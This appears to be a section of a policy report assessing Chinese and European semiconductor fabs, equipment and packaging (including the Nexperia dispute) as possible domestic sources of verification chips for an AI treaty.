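
### Hua Hong and secure chips

Hua Hong publishes revenue by node. The latest full breakdown is for the second quarter of 2026, before Hua Hong merged with a sister company.

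| Node | Share of revenue | Main source of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm and below | 28.6% | Flash memory, power management |
| 90 and 95 nm | 24.3% | Microcontrollers, smart cards |
| 110 and 130 nm | 10.9% | Microcontrollers |
| 150 and 180 nm | 5.3% | Power management, microcontrollers |
| 250 nm | 0.3% | Radio chips |
| 350 nm and above | 30.6% | Power transistors |

Almost a third of this revenue comes from processes too old for a compact digital chip. But Hua Hong is unusually strong in embedded non-volatile memory, which many verification devices would need. According to Hua Hong Grace, this business brought in $200 million in the quarter, 28% of revenue, and grew 42% in a year. Microcontrollers and smart-card chips drove the growth, and smart-card chips share many features with a verification chip.

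华虹宏力's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026) says that 40 nm logic is in mass production and that 40 nm embedded flash, the newest version, reached risk production in the first half of the year. The 55 nm version of embedded flash was already going into products for cars. A government that wanted a proven process in 2026 would probably choose 55 or 90 nm.

In September 2026 Hua Hong completed its purchase of Huali Microelectronics, which runs a 300 mm fab in Shanghai at 65, 55 and 40 nm. Hua Hong's restated accounts raise its second-quarter capacity from 508,000 to 593,000 wafers a month, measured in 200 mm equivalents. The increase equals about 38,000 wafers a month at 300 mm. The parent group kept a newer Huali fab, which makes 28 and 22 nm chips, outside the listed company.

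### Nexchip and the other foundries

China's third-largest foundry is Nexchip, in the inland city of Hefei. The city government set it up in 2015 with Powerchip, a Taiwanese company, mainly to make the chips that drive flat screens. It runs processes from 150 to 55 nm, has moved into 40 nm, and is working on 28 nm. By 2024 it could process more than 100,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, equal in area to over 225,000 wafers of 200 mm. Powerchip has reduced its stake and is now a minority shareholder. Nexchip has also sought to raise money in Hong Kong, with a prospectus dated 30 June 2026, according to its interim results (Nexchip, 2026).

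Nexchip could probably make a simple verification chip, because the display drivers it makes combine digital logic with higher-voltage circuits. It has less experience than Hua Hong with secure products.

Smaller Chinese foundries include CanSemi in Guangzhou, GTA Semiconductor in Shanghai and China Resources Microelectronics in Wuxi. They concentrate on analog and power chips, so a government would probably keep them in reserve for old, simple designs. Pengxinwei, a Shenzhen company with reported links to Huawei, planned a 28 nm fab, but the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in December 2022, and it has published little about its output.

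### Foreign-owned fabs on Chinese soil

Much of the foreign-owned capacity in China is for memory, which Samsung makes in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Wuxi. Three companies have fabs that could make logic or microcontrollers:

| Site | Owner | Nodes | Wafer size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 16 and 28 nm | 300 mm |
| Shanghai | TSMC (Taiwan) | Mainly 130 nm and older | 200 mm |
| Xiamen | UMC (Taiwan) | 22, 28 and 40 nm | 300 mm |
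| Suzhou | UMC (Taiwan) | Mainly 130 nm and older | 200 mm |
| Chengdu | Texas Instruments (United States) | Older analog processes | 200 mm |

All of them pass the location test but fail the ownership test. A third government can also affect production at the Nanjing fab, which needs a US licence to import American equipment and parts. At the end of 2025, the US government replaced the fab's standing permission with a one-year licence. Having to renew that licence every year would make the fab a poor base for a treaty programme lasting decades.

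China could seize the foreign fabs in a crisis and might keep many of the engineers, who are Chinese, but it would lose the head offices' support. Excluding these fabs leaves out some of China's best 28 nm production, but the Chinese-owned SMIC and Huali offer the same node.

### How China built so much

The expansion began with state money from the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, often called the Big Fund, which the central government set up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with 204 billion yuan, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, then worth about $47 billion. These funds buy shares in chip companies and individual fabs, so the money doesn't always appear as a subsidy in the companies' accounts.

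City governments also invest in new fabs. For Fab 9, its second 300 mm fab in Wuxi, Hua Hong formed a company with $4.02 billion in capital. Hua Hong and its subsidiary took 51%, the second Big Fund 29%, and a Wuxi city company 20%. The city gains jobs and suppliers, and Hua Hong gets a fab while supplying about half of the initial capital. SMIC uses similar partnerships. Outside shareholders in its subsidiaries were entitled to 34% of its third-quarter profit, as calculated by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). SMIC also put $1.3 billion into associated companies that quarter but did not name them.

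Local demand fills the fabs. Many Chinese firms came to see foreign supply as risky because of American sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and on SMIC in 2020, and officials pressed carmakers to buy more chips at home. SMIC describes "a sharp increase in the need for localized production" in the car and industrial markets. Those markets accounted for 19% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 12% a year earlier. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC reallocated capacity because Chinese customers' demand was growing faster than demand overall. The article, in a state-run newspaper, also cites unnamed observers who call the shift irreversible, but the sales figures are better evidence than that prediction. SMIC says overseas companies still dominate microcontrollers for cars and industry.

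Chinese fabs also bought foreign machines early. In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales, as customers took delivery of equipment that later rules might have blocked. Fabs used some of the machines immediately and had others available for expansion.

The US rules of October 2022 did not start the expansion of mature-node fabs, since SMIC had already announced all four of its big new fabs by then (see the dates in the next table). The rules restricted tools and American staff for Chinese logic production at 16 or 14 nm and below, which made 28 nm the newest node at which a Chinese fab could expand fairly freely. These limits are usually said to have pushed engineers and equipment towards mature nodes, and they probably did affect how companies later spent their money.

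| New fab | Announced | Planned 300 mm wafers a month | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, Beijing | July 2020 | 100,000 | Trial production by the end of 2022, then volume |
| SMIC, Shenzhen | March 2021 | 40,000 | In production by the end of 2022 |
| SMIC, Lingang (Shanghai) | September 2021 | 100,000 | Main building complete by the end of 2022; output not published |
| SMIC, Xiqing (Tianjin) | August 2022 | 100,000 | Under construction by the end of 2022; output not published |
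| Hua Hong, Wuxi Fab 9 | January 2023 | 83,000 | Production from late 2024; all tools on site by June 2026 |
| Hua Hong, third Wuxi fab | By November 2026 | Not stated | Under way |

SMIC's four new fabs would have a combined capacity of 340,000 300 mm wafers a month, equivalent to 765,000 200 mm wafers. Between the end of 2020 and September 2026, the company's total capacity in 200 mm equivalents rose by 596,000 wafers a month, from about 521,000 to 1,117,000. If all of that increase came from the new fabs, they had reached 78% of their planned capacity. The share is probably lower, because SMIC also expanded some older sites. Growth has been uneven. KrASIA's *SMIC posts revenue growth in Q4 as expansion weighs on margins* puts the 2025 increase at about 111,000 wafers a month, on capital spending of $8.1 billion.

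The same method works for Fab 9. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Reports 2025 Fourth Quarter Results* (2026) puts the company's capacity at 391,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, when Fab 9 had barely opened. Subtracting that figure and Huali's 85,000 from the latest total leaves 160,000, or about 71,000 wafers of 300 mm. Fab 9 is therefore well into volume production but probably had not reached the 83,000 that Hua Hong was aiming for by the end of September.

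### Does China have too much capacity?

American and European officials argue that Chinese fabs can sell chips for less than an unsubsidised company could because the state bears much of the cost of building them. They say competitors then lose orders, cut investment and eventually close fabs, leaving former customers dependent on China. Powerchip, for example, lost much of its display-driver business to cheaper Chinese foundries, including Nexchip, which it had helped create.

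Hua Hong Semiconductor's 2025 accounts give some support to critics who say the state is paying for cheap chips. The company reports that its fabs ran at 106% of capacity that year, yet it lost $111 million. Outside investors in its subsidiaries, largely state funds and the city of Wuxi, absorbed a loss of $166 million, which left Hua Hong's own shareholders with a profit of $55 million.

However, new fabs often lose money at first even without subsidies, because the cost of the machines weighs most heavily in the early years. The outside investors' loss had shrunk to about $3 million by the third quarter of 2026, although the addition of Huali makes the comparison imperfect. Hua Hong's gross margin had also risen, from 11.8% in 2025 to 24.6%, or 19.9% without Huali. State investors may simply have financed the business until it became profitable, when private investors might not have waited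 that long.

China's government replies that it is building for its own market and that other governments subsidise chips too, as the United States does through the CHIPS Act. In 2024 China imported more than twice as many chips by value as it exported. SMIC now earns 91% of its revenue from Chinese customers, up from the 86% that TrendForce reported a year earlier. This only partly supports the government's reply, since many of those customers put the chips into phones and appliances for export. At Hua Hong, by contrast, China's share of sales fell from 83% to 79% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while revenue from North America rose by 77%.

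The figures for 2026 show little sign of a surplus. *China’s SMIC, Hua Hong Post Triple-Digit Profit Gains for Second Quarter* (Zhang, 2026) attributes the two companies' profit gains partly to tight supply at older nodes. 凤凰网 estimates that SMIC's average revenue per wafer rose by about 11% in the year to the third quarter, although a change in products accounts for some of the increase. The brokerage report *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) says SMIC's management expects wafers to stay scarce through 2027.

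They also report that demand for phone chips and cheaper consumer chips is weak, so SMIC has moved capacity from those products to specialised memory and power chips for AI equipment. This illustrates the OECD's point that surpluses are hard to measure when fabs can switch products. An analyst who counted SMIC's phone-chip lines as surplus would have to revise the count a few months later, once those lines were making power chips.

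The claim of excess capacity is therefore weak for 2026, but it is a reasonable warning about later years. If demand from AI data centres fell, Chinese fabs could keep producing, because they would still have their machines and investors who had already tolerated losses. For verification, the greater danger would be to other countries, because a price war could close the few fabs that a smaller state relies on for its own chips.

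### Machines and materials

China easily passes the location and ownership tests at every node from 180 to 28 nm, but has more trouble with the supply and tool tests. Hua Hong (华虹宏力) tells investors that it buys much of its main production equipment and raw materials from outside China, and that changes in export controls could restrict its production. SMIC lists possible shortages of equipment, parts, raw materials, software and support among its risks, and says it is developing new suppliers. Both companies have good reason to advertise their independence at home, so these admissions are fairly credible.

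The next table gives a rough judgement of what Chinese suppliers can provide. "In production" means Chinese fabs use the product on commercial wafers, though not necessarily for every step.

| Item | 90 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Machines on offer, little sign of volume use | Machine on a government list, no known volume use | Immersion machine in trials |
| Etching | In production | In production | In production for many steps |
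| Deposition | In production | In production | In production for many steps |
| Inspection | In production for some tasks | In production for some tasks | Large gaps |
| Resists for the finest layers | Small volumes | Small volumes | Small volumes, many still under test |
| Blank wafers | In production | In production | In production |

Lithography is the main obstacle. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has for years advertised a dry 193 nm machine for the 90 nm node, but its commercial success has come mostly in packaging and other less demanding work. In September 2024 China's industry ministry published a list of new equipment that it wanted companies to adopt. It included two lithography machines:

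| Light | Resolution | Alignment error between layers |
|---|---|---|
| 248 nm | 110 nm or better | 25 nm or less |
| 193 nm, dry | 65 nm or better | 8 nm or less |

Going by their stated specifications, the first machine would suit 180 and 130 nm chips, and the second comes close to ASML's dry machine. Engineers usually want the alignment error to be no more than about a quarter of the smallest feature's size, and both machines meet that standard. But the list was for equipment without an established market, and the ministry did not say how many machines existed, how fast they worked or how often they broke down.

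The evidence is thinner at 28 nm. In 2025 SMIC was reportedly testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. A machine being tested in a fab is further along than a laboratory prototype, but chipmakers normally spend a year or more adjusting a new scanner before using it on commercial wafers. China has enough imported immersion machines to keep making 28 nm chips for now. But broken ones could be hard to replace, because the Dutch government has required export licences for ASML's better immersion machines since 2023 and for two older models since 2024.

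Chinese companies have done much better with the machines that add and remove material. AMEC and Naura sell etching tools that fabs use at 28 nm and below. Naura and Piotech make deposition tools, and Hwatsing makes polishing machines. China's small shares of the world market for these tools understate the range of steps they can handle, because established fabs rarely replace a foreign tool that works. Press reports in late 2025 described an unpublished rule requiring chipmakers that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. If officials enforce it, domestic tools will run in production long enough to expose their faults.

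Inspection is the next weakest area after lithography. Skyverse and a few other companies sell machines that measure films and find particles on blank wafers. Finding a tiny flaw in a finished pattern is harder, and Chinese fabs still rely heavily on KLA, an American company. A fab could work without the best inspection tools at 90 or 180 nm. More of its chips would be defective, but that could be acceptable for an order of small verification chips.

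Wafers are China's smallest supply problem, because National Silicon Industry Group and Eswin make 300 mm wafers in large quantities and several companies make the 200 mm size. Chinese suppliers meet much of the country's need for older kinds of photoresist, but only some of its need for 248 nm resists and little of its need for 193 nm resists. Customers have approved 193 nm resists from the Jiangsu company Nata for 50 nm flash memory and 55 nm logic, but these resists may not work in another fab's process. Chinese resist makers also still import some of their ingredients.

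Verification chips would need little resist, so market share overstates the problem for a treaty. If each chip has ten layers that need 193 nm resist, and each layer takes 3 millilitres per wafer, then 1,500 wafers of small verification chips a month would use 45 litres, or about half a tonne a year. Nata planned its 193 nm production line for 25 tonnes a year. China could therefore probably supply a small programme at 65 or 90 nm, provided that it had tested the Chinese resist before imports stopped.

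A similar calculation applies to slow lithography machines. If each of the 18,000 wafers goes through lithography 25 times, the programme needs 450,000 wafer exposures a year. A good commercial machine processes around 200 wafers an hour. A machine that processed only 20 an hour and ran only half the time would complete about 88,000 exposures a year, so six of them would be enough.

Masks, packaging and design software matter most for protection against tampering. SMIC makes its own masks, although the machines that write them are foreign. JCET and other Chinese companies package chips on a huge scale. China is weaker in design software. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of such software to China for about five weeks, which showed the risk to Chinese designers who depended on American tools. Empyrean, the leading Chinese supplier, is strongest in tools for analog chips, but a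 simple digital chip at 90 nm would need much less capable software than a modern processor.

### Chinese FPGAs and security chips

China has a better choice of home-made security chips than of home-made FPGAs. The best evidence is Hua Hong's smart-card business, which makes 90 and 95 nm wafers in the company's own Chinese fabs. The technology is well established, and Hua Hong Grace (华虹宏力) lists a 2013 national prize for its methods of making chips with embedded memory. Chinese firms such as Fudan Microelectronics and Unigroup's Tongxin design chips for bank cards, identity cards and SIM cards. For the simplest jobs, such as storing a key or signing a result, an inspector might need only new software on one of these chips.

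FPGAs are harder to trace. The main Chinese suppliers work at suitable nodes but do not consistently say where a given product is made.

| Company | Typical nodes | Where the chips are made |
|---|---|---|
| Gowin | 55 and 22 nm | TSMC, at least for its main families |
| Anlogic | 55 and 28 nm | Not consistently disclosed |
| Pango Microsystems | 55, 40 and 28 nm | Not consistently disclosed |
| Fudan Microelectronics | 65 and 28 nm | Not consistently disclosed |

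An inspector who bought a Chinese-branded FPGA without asking for the wafer records might receive a chip made in Taiwan. A chip from TSMC's Nanjing fab would not qualify either, because the fab fails the ownership test. The Chinese government could require domestic production. SMIC and Huali offer every node in the table, and American export rules have given FPGA companies a strong reason to move to Chinese foundries. But moving a design to another foundry might take a year or two.

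Some of Gowin's 55 nm FPGAs have on-chip flash memory, and Hua Hong has a 55 nm process with embedded flash. A version made in Wuxi or Shanghai would suit verification well if the company agreed to develop it.

### How old would an all-Chinese line have to be?

If China lost access to imports but kept its foreign machines, it could probably go on making verification chips at 90 nm and above for years, and at 65 nm for nearly as long. It has wafers, gases and enough resist for a small programme, and it has hundreds of foreign machines that technicians could strip for parts. At 28 nm, the immersion machines and their resists would probably limit production sooner. How much sooner depends on stocks of spare parts.

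A line with only Chinese machines would have to use an older node, most plausibly 180 nm. That node needs only 248 nm light for the finest layers, works on 200 mm wafers, and commonly uses aluminium wiring, so the fab can skip copper plating. Chinese suppliers offer some kind of machine for every major step. If the government made it a priority, China would have perhaps a four-in-five chance of getting a small 180 nm line working within two years, and only a slightly lower chance at 130 nm.

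The chance of an all-Chinese line is closer to even at 90 nm, because it depends on whether the Chinese dry 193 nm machine works reliably on real wafers. At 65 nm the same machine would be at the limit of its stated resolution. An all-Chinese 28 nm line has perhaps a one-in-ten chance within two years, although success in the immersion trials could quickly raise the odds.

These are guesses, and secrecy could make them wrong in either direction. A Chinese company might hide a working scanner to avoid new sanctions, or exaggerate the performance of a disappointing one to attract state money. In 2020 Huawei was reported to be planning a Shanghai line without American technology that would start at 45 nm and reach 28 nm by the end of 2021, but no public evidence followed that it had met the schedule. A year of yield figures from a line with only Chinese machines would be much more convincing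 than such reports, but no Chinese foundry appears to have published any.

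## Europe: many fabs, divided ownership and packaging abroad

Europe has fabs at nodes from 180 nm down to 28 nm and below. But foreign companies control its largest foundries, European chipmakers mostly make their own products, and much of the packaging happens in Asia. A European treaty party could probably still get verification chips from STMicroelectronics at 28 nm or X-FAB at 110 to 180 nm if it arranged access and packaging in advance.

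The table converts capacity to 200 mm wafers a month. Many European companies do not publish capacity by site.

| Site | Company and home of its main owner | Nodes | Capacity (WSPM) | Takes outside designs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Germany | GlobalFoundries (Abu Dhabi) | 22 and 28 nm, some older | 178,000 | Yes |
| Dresden, Germany | ESMC (Taiwan), not yet open | 12 to 28 nm | 90,000 planned | Yes |
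| Dresden, Germany | Bosch (Germany) | 65 nm | Not published | Not routinely |
| Dresden, Germany | Infineon (Germany) | About 90 nm and older | Not published | Not routinely |
| Crolles, France | STMicroelectronics (France and Italy) | 28 nm and older | 137,000 planned for 2027 | Sometimes |
| Corbeil-Essonnes, France | X-FAB (Belgium) | 110 to 180 nm | Not published | Yes |
| Avezzano, Italy | LFoundry (China) | 110 and 150 nm | About 40,000 | Yes |
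| Nijmegen, Netherlands | NXP (Netherlands) | About 140 nm and older | Not published | Not routinely |

### European-owned fabs

STMicroelectronics (ST) is the only European-owned company with a large 28 nm fab. The French and Italian governments jointly hold 27.5% of its shares, which is enough for effective control if they agree, but they don't always agree. In 2025 Italy's government tried and failed to remove the chief executive.

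ST mainly makes its own chips, but it has more experience with outside designs than Texas Instruments does. Universities and small companies have for years sent designs to ST through CMP, a service in Grenoble that puts several customers' chips on one wafer, so process design kits for outsiders already exist. The doubled order for ten million small verification chips would use about 1% of the capacity that ST plans at Crolles. ST also has fabs at Rousset in southern France, where it makes microcontrollers and secure chips, and at Agrate near Milan, where it concentrates on analog chips, power chips and sensors.

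X-FAB is a true foundry, and its largest shareholders are Belgian investors. Its French fab at Corbeil-Essonnes, a former IBM plant, is the best match for a simple verification chip. Its fabs in Erfurt and Dresden mostly run processes of 350 nm and older, so they would be poorly suited to compact digital logic.

Bosch opened its Dresden fab in 2021 to supply its own car-electronics business. Infineon has long made microcontrollers and smart-card chips in Dresden, but, like NXP, it buys its newer ones from foundries, mostly in Asia. According to Dutch press reports in 2025, NXP plans to close its Nijmegen fab over about a decade and move production to fabs elsewhere that use larger wafers, so the Nijmegen fab might close before a treaty programme that started there ends.

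A fab's location and ownership need separate tests. LFoundry's fab in Avezzano, Italy, for example, accepts outside designs at useful nodes, but a Chinese company has owned LFoundry since 2019.

The German state of Brandenburg owns IHP, a research institute in Frankfurt an der Oder with a 200 mm line at 130 nm. IHP accepts outside designs and has published an open-source design kit, as SkyWater has. It could plausibly fill very small orders, such as the comparison devices for an auditing room, but not orders for millions of security chips.

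The United Kingdom has few fabs left that could make silicon logic. In 2022 the government ordered Nexperia, then Chinese-controlled, to sell the country's largest fab, in Newport, Wales. The American company Vishay bought it and uses it to make power chips. Nexperia still makes simple power components in Manchester. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence bought a fab in County Durham, now called Octric, to protect military supply. It uses gallium arsenide, which suits radar and radio chips rather than digital logic.

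### New capacity in Dresden

Dresden is getting three publicly subsidised projects, and two of them could make verification chips.

| Project | Public money | Progress in 2026 | Added capacity (WSPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMC | €5 billion | Structure topped out on 14 September | 90,000 |
| GlobalFoundries expansion | Up to €495 million | Structure topped out on 9 October | At least 9,000 |
| Infineon Smart Power Fab | About €920 million | Opened on 2 July | None suitable for logic |

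ESMC (European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is a joint venture led by TSMC. Bosch, Infineon and NXP each hold 10%, according to Evertiq's *Construction at TSMC's Dresden plant could be weeks away*, which leaves TSMC with 70%. NXP's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* puts planned output at 40,000 300 mm wafers a month, on 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes. That is equivalent to 90,000 200 mm wafers, the same figure the OECD gives for all of Germany's planned mature-logic capacity. Germany's other planned capacity is therefore mainly power and analog.

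The head of ESMC said in September that construction was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). *台積電ESMC估2027年底生產* (廖, 2026) reports that production should start at the end of 2027. Before then, ESMC would still need to install and adjust its machines, which TrendForce expected it to start doing in the second half of 2026. A government should probably not count on chips from ESMC before 2028.

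ESMC will greatly improve Europe's position on the location test but will do much less for control. The three European shareholders together could not outvote TSMC, and the fab will depend on processes that TSMC developed in Taiwan. Still, the shareholders give Europe local companies with a say in how the fab is run and engineers who will know how it works, both of which Europe lacks at the GlobalFoundries fab.

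The €1.1 billion expansion of GlobalFoundries' Dresden site should raise its capacity from up to 950,000 wafers (300 mm) a year to more than a million by the end of 2028, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries tops out Dresden expansion* (2026). Tom's Hardware gives a target of 1.5 million, but the lower figure is more credible because it comes from the company's own announcement. Even before the expansion, the small verification chips would need less than 1% of the site's annual capacity.

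The expansion matters more for security than for volume. GlobalFoundries says it will be able to offer processes and data flows that stay entirely within Europe, for customers such as critical infrastructure operators. This could keep a chip's design files away from the company's American and Asian sites, but it would not change who controls the company or loosen its ties to the US government. A European inspector checking China might accept that, but a European third party probably could not, because its job in the auditing room is to be independent of both rivals.

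Infineon's new fab is the only one of the three projects that has opened, but it does not add capacity for verification chips. *Infineon opens €5 billion Dresden fab, EU Chips Act's first win* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a source of power chips for AI data centres. *Infineon opens Dresden chip plant ahead of schedule, boosting global supply capacity* (Hsiao, 2026) also lists electric vehicles and renewable energy among its markets. None of these uses requires dense digital logic.

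### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and very simple logic chips, so it is not a candidate to make verification chips. But its recent history is the best available evidence of what happens when a European chipmaker loses access to foreign packaging.

Nexperia has its headquarters in Nijmegen and was once part of NXP. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it in 2019. Nexperia made most of its wafers at two older 200 mm fabs, in Hamburg and Manchester, and sent most of those wafers to China for packaging and testing. According to S&P Global (2025), Wingtech's chair said that 80% of Nexperia's capacity for finished products was in mainland China, with 70% at a single site in Dongguan.

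The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia because it feared that the company's production and knowledge were moving to China. The minister used a 1952 law that none of his predecessors had invoked, and other European governments had no say. On 7 October, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and removed Wingtech's authority over Nexperia's shares, according to Just Auto.

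China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. The European fabs could still make wafers, but their customers needed finished chips. Within days, manufacturers in Germany and Central Europe faced shortages, according to the SOAS China Institute's *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain* (2025). Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that some carmakers had only a few days' supply. In late October Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese managers had not paid for them, which left the company split in two.

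China began granting exemptions from the export ban in November, after talks with the United States. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November but, according to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, kept the right to reinstate it. The court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and left nearly all the shares with an administrator.

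The dispute is now being fought in Chinese and Dutch courts. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia has sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in Amsterdam, accusing them of building a rival supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop parts of a Chinese lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no force in China.

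Wingtech says the officials appointed by the Dutch court want it to keep the Chinese companies and accept a minority stake in the rest, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The same article reports that the officials deny trying to divide the company and say Wingtech's own actions have already separated it. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He also said the Dutch side was gaining business from customers who wanted a supply chain without China.

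The split led Nexperia to book $1.18 billion in one-off losses. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company has removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts. Its underlying business still made an operating profit of about $414 million in 2025.

### What happens when packaging stops

China's power in the Nexperia dispute came from the packaging plants. Nexperia's European managers, with the court's backing, controlled the Hamburg and Manchester fabs throughout, but this did not get chips to carmakers. CEPA, an American think tank, is therefore only partly right to treat the dispute as a question of who owns the fabs and can shut them down. A state could have a domestic fab, a domestic owner and full stocks of wafers and photoresist, and still fail the supply test in practice because it could not turn wafers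 into finished chips.

The Chinese half of Nexperia had to replace the wafers that the European half had supplied. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it reached mass production on 300 mm wafers less than 11 months after the wafer cutoff. That claim comes from the company and appeared in a state-run newspaper, but Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* also reports that the Dongguan plant has resumed work. The European half had to replace the packaging that the Chinese half had supplied, and a year later it was still adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

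Scale probably explains why this comparison seems to contradict the view that packaging is the easiest stage to bring home. Nexperia sells roughly 100 billion components a year, often for a cent or two each, so it needs huge plants with low costs. A treaty party might need ten million verification chips, about a ten-thousandth as many, and could pay far more for each one. Nexperia's Chinese half could also turn to a large domestic foundry industry, whereas Europe has few packaging plants with spare capacity.

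A treaty party would also have to worry about chips returned from a packaging plant it no longer controlled. In November 2025, Nexperia warned customers that products made at its Chinese plants after 13 October might not be authentic or meet its quality requirements, according to Techzine. A carmaker could test such parts and perhaps use them, but an inspector would have to discard verification chips that came with the same warning.

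Europe does have some packaging capacity. ST runs a large plant in Malta and packages space electronics at Rennes in France. The American company Amkor has a plant in Porto, and took over some of the finishing work for GlobalFoundries' Dresden wafers under a 2023 agreement. A European party could use one of these sites or build a small, guarded line. The capacity Nexperia is adding in Southeast Asia would not help, because it avoids China but is still outside Europe.

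The Dutch intervention also complicates the ownership test, because a European court took away a foreign owner's voting power within a week of the government's order, without nationalising the company. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares remain Wingtech's property and that the minister's order played no role in the decision. The court acted on complaints from Nexperia's own European executives. A government could not rely on executives at GlobalFoundries or ESMC to bring similar complaints, and taking control of the Dresden sites would not give it the parent companies' engineers, software or plants abroad.

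### Lithography, materials and secure chips

Europe is stronger in lithography than any other region. ASML makes both dry and immersion machines in the Netherlands, with lenses from Zeiss in southern Germany.

But ASML relies on lasers made outside Europe. The lasers that produce 248 and 193 nm light come mainly from its subsidiary in San Diego, and the main alternative supplier, Gigaphoton, is Japanese. An American export ban could therefore interrupt European production of lithography machines. Europe could keep its existing scanners running for a while with stored lasers and spare parts.

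The rest of the tool test is harder for Europe.

| Equipment | European position |
|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML leads the world, but imports lasers and other modules |
| Deposition | ASM International, a Dutch company, is strong in depositing films one atomic layer at a time |
| Etching | Only specialised suppliers; a normal fab imports its machines from the United States or Japan |
| Ion implantation and polishing | Small suppliers, with little presence in large fabs |
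| Electron-beam writing | German and Austrian companies make machines for masks and for small batches of chips |

Europe thus fails the tool test, mainly because its chipmakers need foreign etching machines. It would have some bargaining power in a dispute, since American and Japanese chipmakers need ASML just as much. However, China also depends on ASML, and that did not prevent the Nexperia shortage. Beijing relaxed its export ban as a result of talks with Washington.

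Materials are less of a problem. Siltronic makes wafers in Germany, and Soitec in France makes the special wafers that GlobalFoundries needs for its 22 nm process. Merck and BASF supply chemicals, and Air Liquide supplies gases. A mask shop in Dresden, which GlobalFoundries owns jointly with a Japanese company, could keep the sensitive step of mask-making inside Europe. The clearest gap is photoresist for 193 nm light, because Japanese companies dominate the supply. Ownership matters for materials too, since Okmetic, which makes silicon wafers in Finland, has had a Chinese owner since 2016.

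Europe's most useful advantage for verification may be its experience with secure chips. Infineon, NXP and ST are among the world's largest suppliers of chips for bank cards and passports. Before such a chip gets a high-level security certificate, independent laboratories attack samples of it, and auditors visit the sites where companies design, make and package it. Europe therefore already has people who know how to guard a production line and track each wafer through it, although certification would not prove that a chip was free of hidden circuitry. A buyer would still have to ask where a given product was made, because much of the newest production is in Asia.

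Europe also has FPGAs of its own, although they are much smaller businesses than their American rivals:

| Company | Process | Where the wafers are made |
|---|---|---|
| NanoXplore (France) | 65 and 28 nm | ST, in France |
| Cologne Chip (Germany) | 28 nm | GlobalFoundries, in Dresden |

NanoXplore's FPGAs are expensive because they are designed for satellites, but a European company makes them in Europe. Cologne Chip's FPGAs are cheap and work with open-source design tools that an inspector could check, but the ownership of the fab that makes them is a weakness for this purpose. With either company's FPGAs, a European party could begin testing network taps and comparison devices without waiting for a new chip.

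### The European Chips Act

The European Union's Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The EU's auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission itself forecast a share of only 11.7% for 2030. Member states provide most of the money for new fabs, and the Commission decides whether each subsidy is legal. For example, I-Connect007 reports that Germany is paying the whole €5 billion subsidy for ESMC.

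The Act's crisis powers are of limited use to a treaty party. In a severe shortage, the Commission can require certain subsidised fabs to put particular orders first, but only after the member states agree that there is a crisis affecting critical sectors. A delay to a few thousand wafers of verification chips is very unlikely to qualify. A government would do better to write priority access into a subsidy agreement, while the company is still seeking the money.

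The Commission has been preparing a revision of the 2023 Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0. The current Act applies until a successor completes the EU's legislative process, which usually takes more than a year. For verification, the most valuable change would be support for packaging and European-owned foundries. As in the United States, the largest awards so far have gone to domestic production, regardless of who owned it.

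### Would the EU be the party, or its members?

Cankaya's rule requires domestic fabrication and assembly, but it is unclear what "domestic" means for a European state. If the EU were the party to the treaty, it could design a chip in Germany, fabricate it in France and package it in Malta. If France were the party and trusted only its own territory, it would have to do all three in France.

The EU runs trade policy, but its treaties leave national security to the member states. The Nexperia intervention, for example, was a national decision under a national law. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, offers a precedent for acting together. It has been a party to nuclear safeguards agreements alongside its member states since the 1970s, and its inspectors work with international inspectors. An AI treaty could copy that arrangement, with the EU buying the chips and its members agreeing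 to treat each other's fabs as their own.

| Party | Best fabs under European control | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | ST at 28 nm, X-FAB at 110 to 180 nm | Members would have to trust each other's sites |
| France | ST at Crolles | Shares control of ST with Italy |
| Germany | Bosch at 65 nm, Infineon at about 90 nm | Foreign owners control the 22 and 28 nm foundries |
| Italy | ST at Agrate | Mostly analog and power production |
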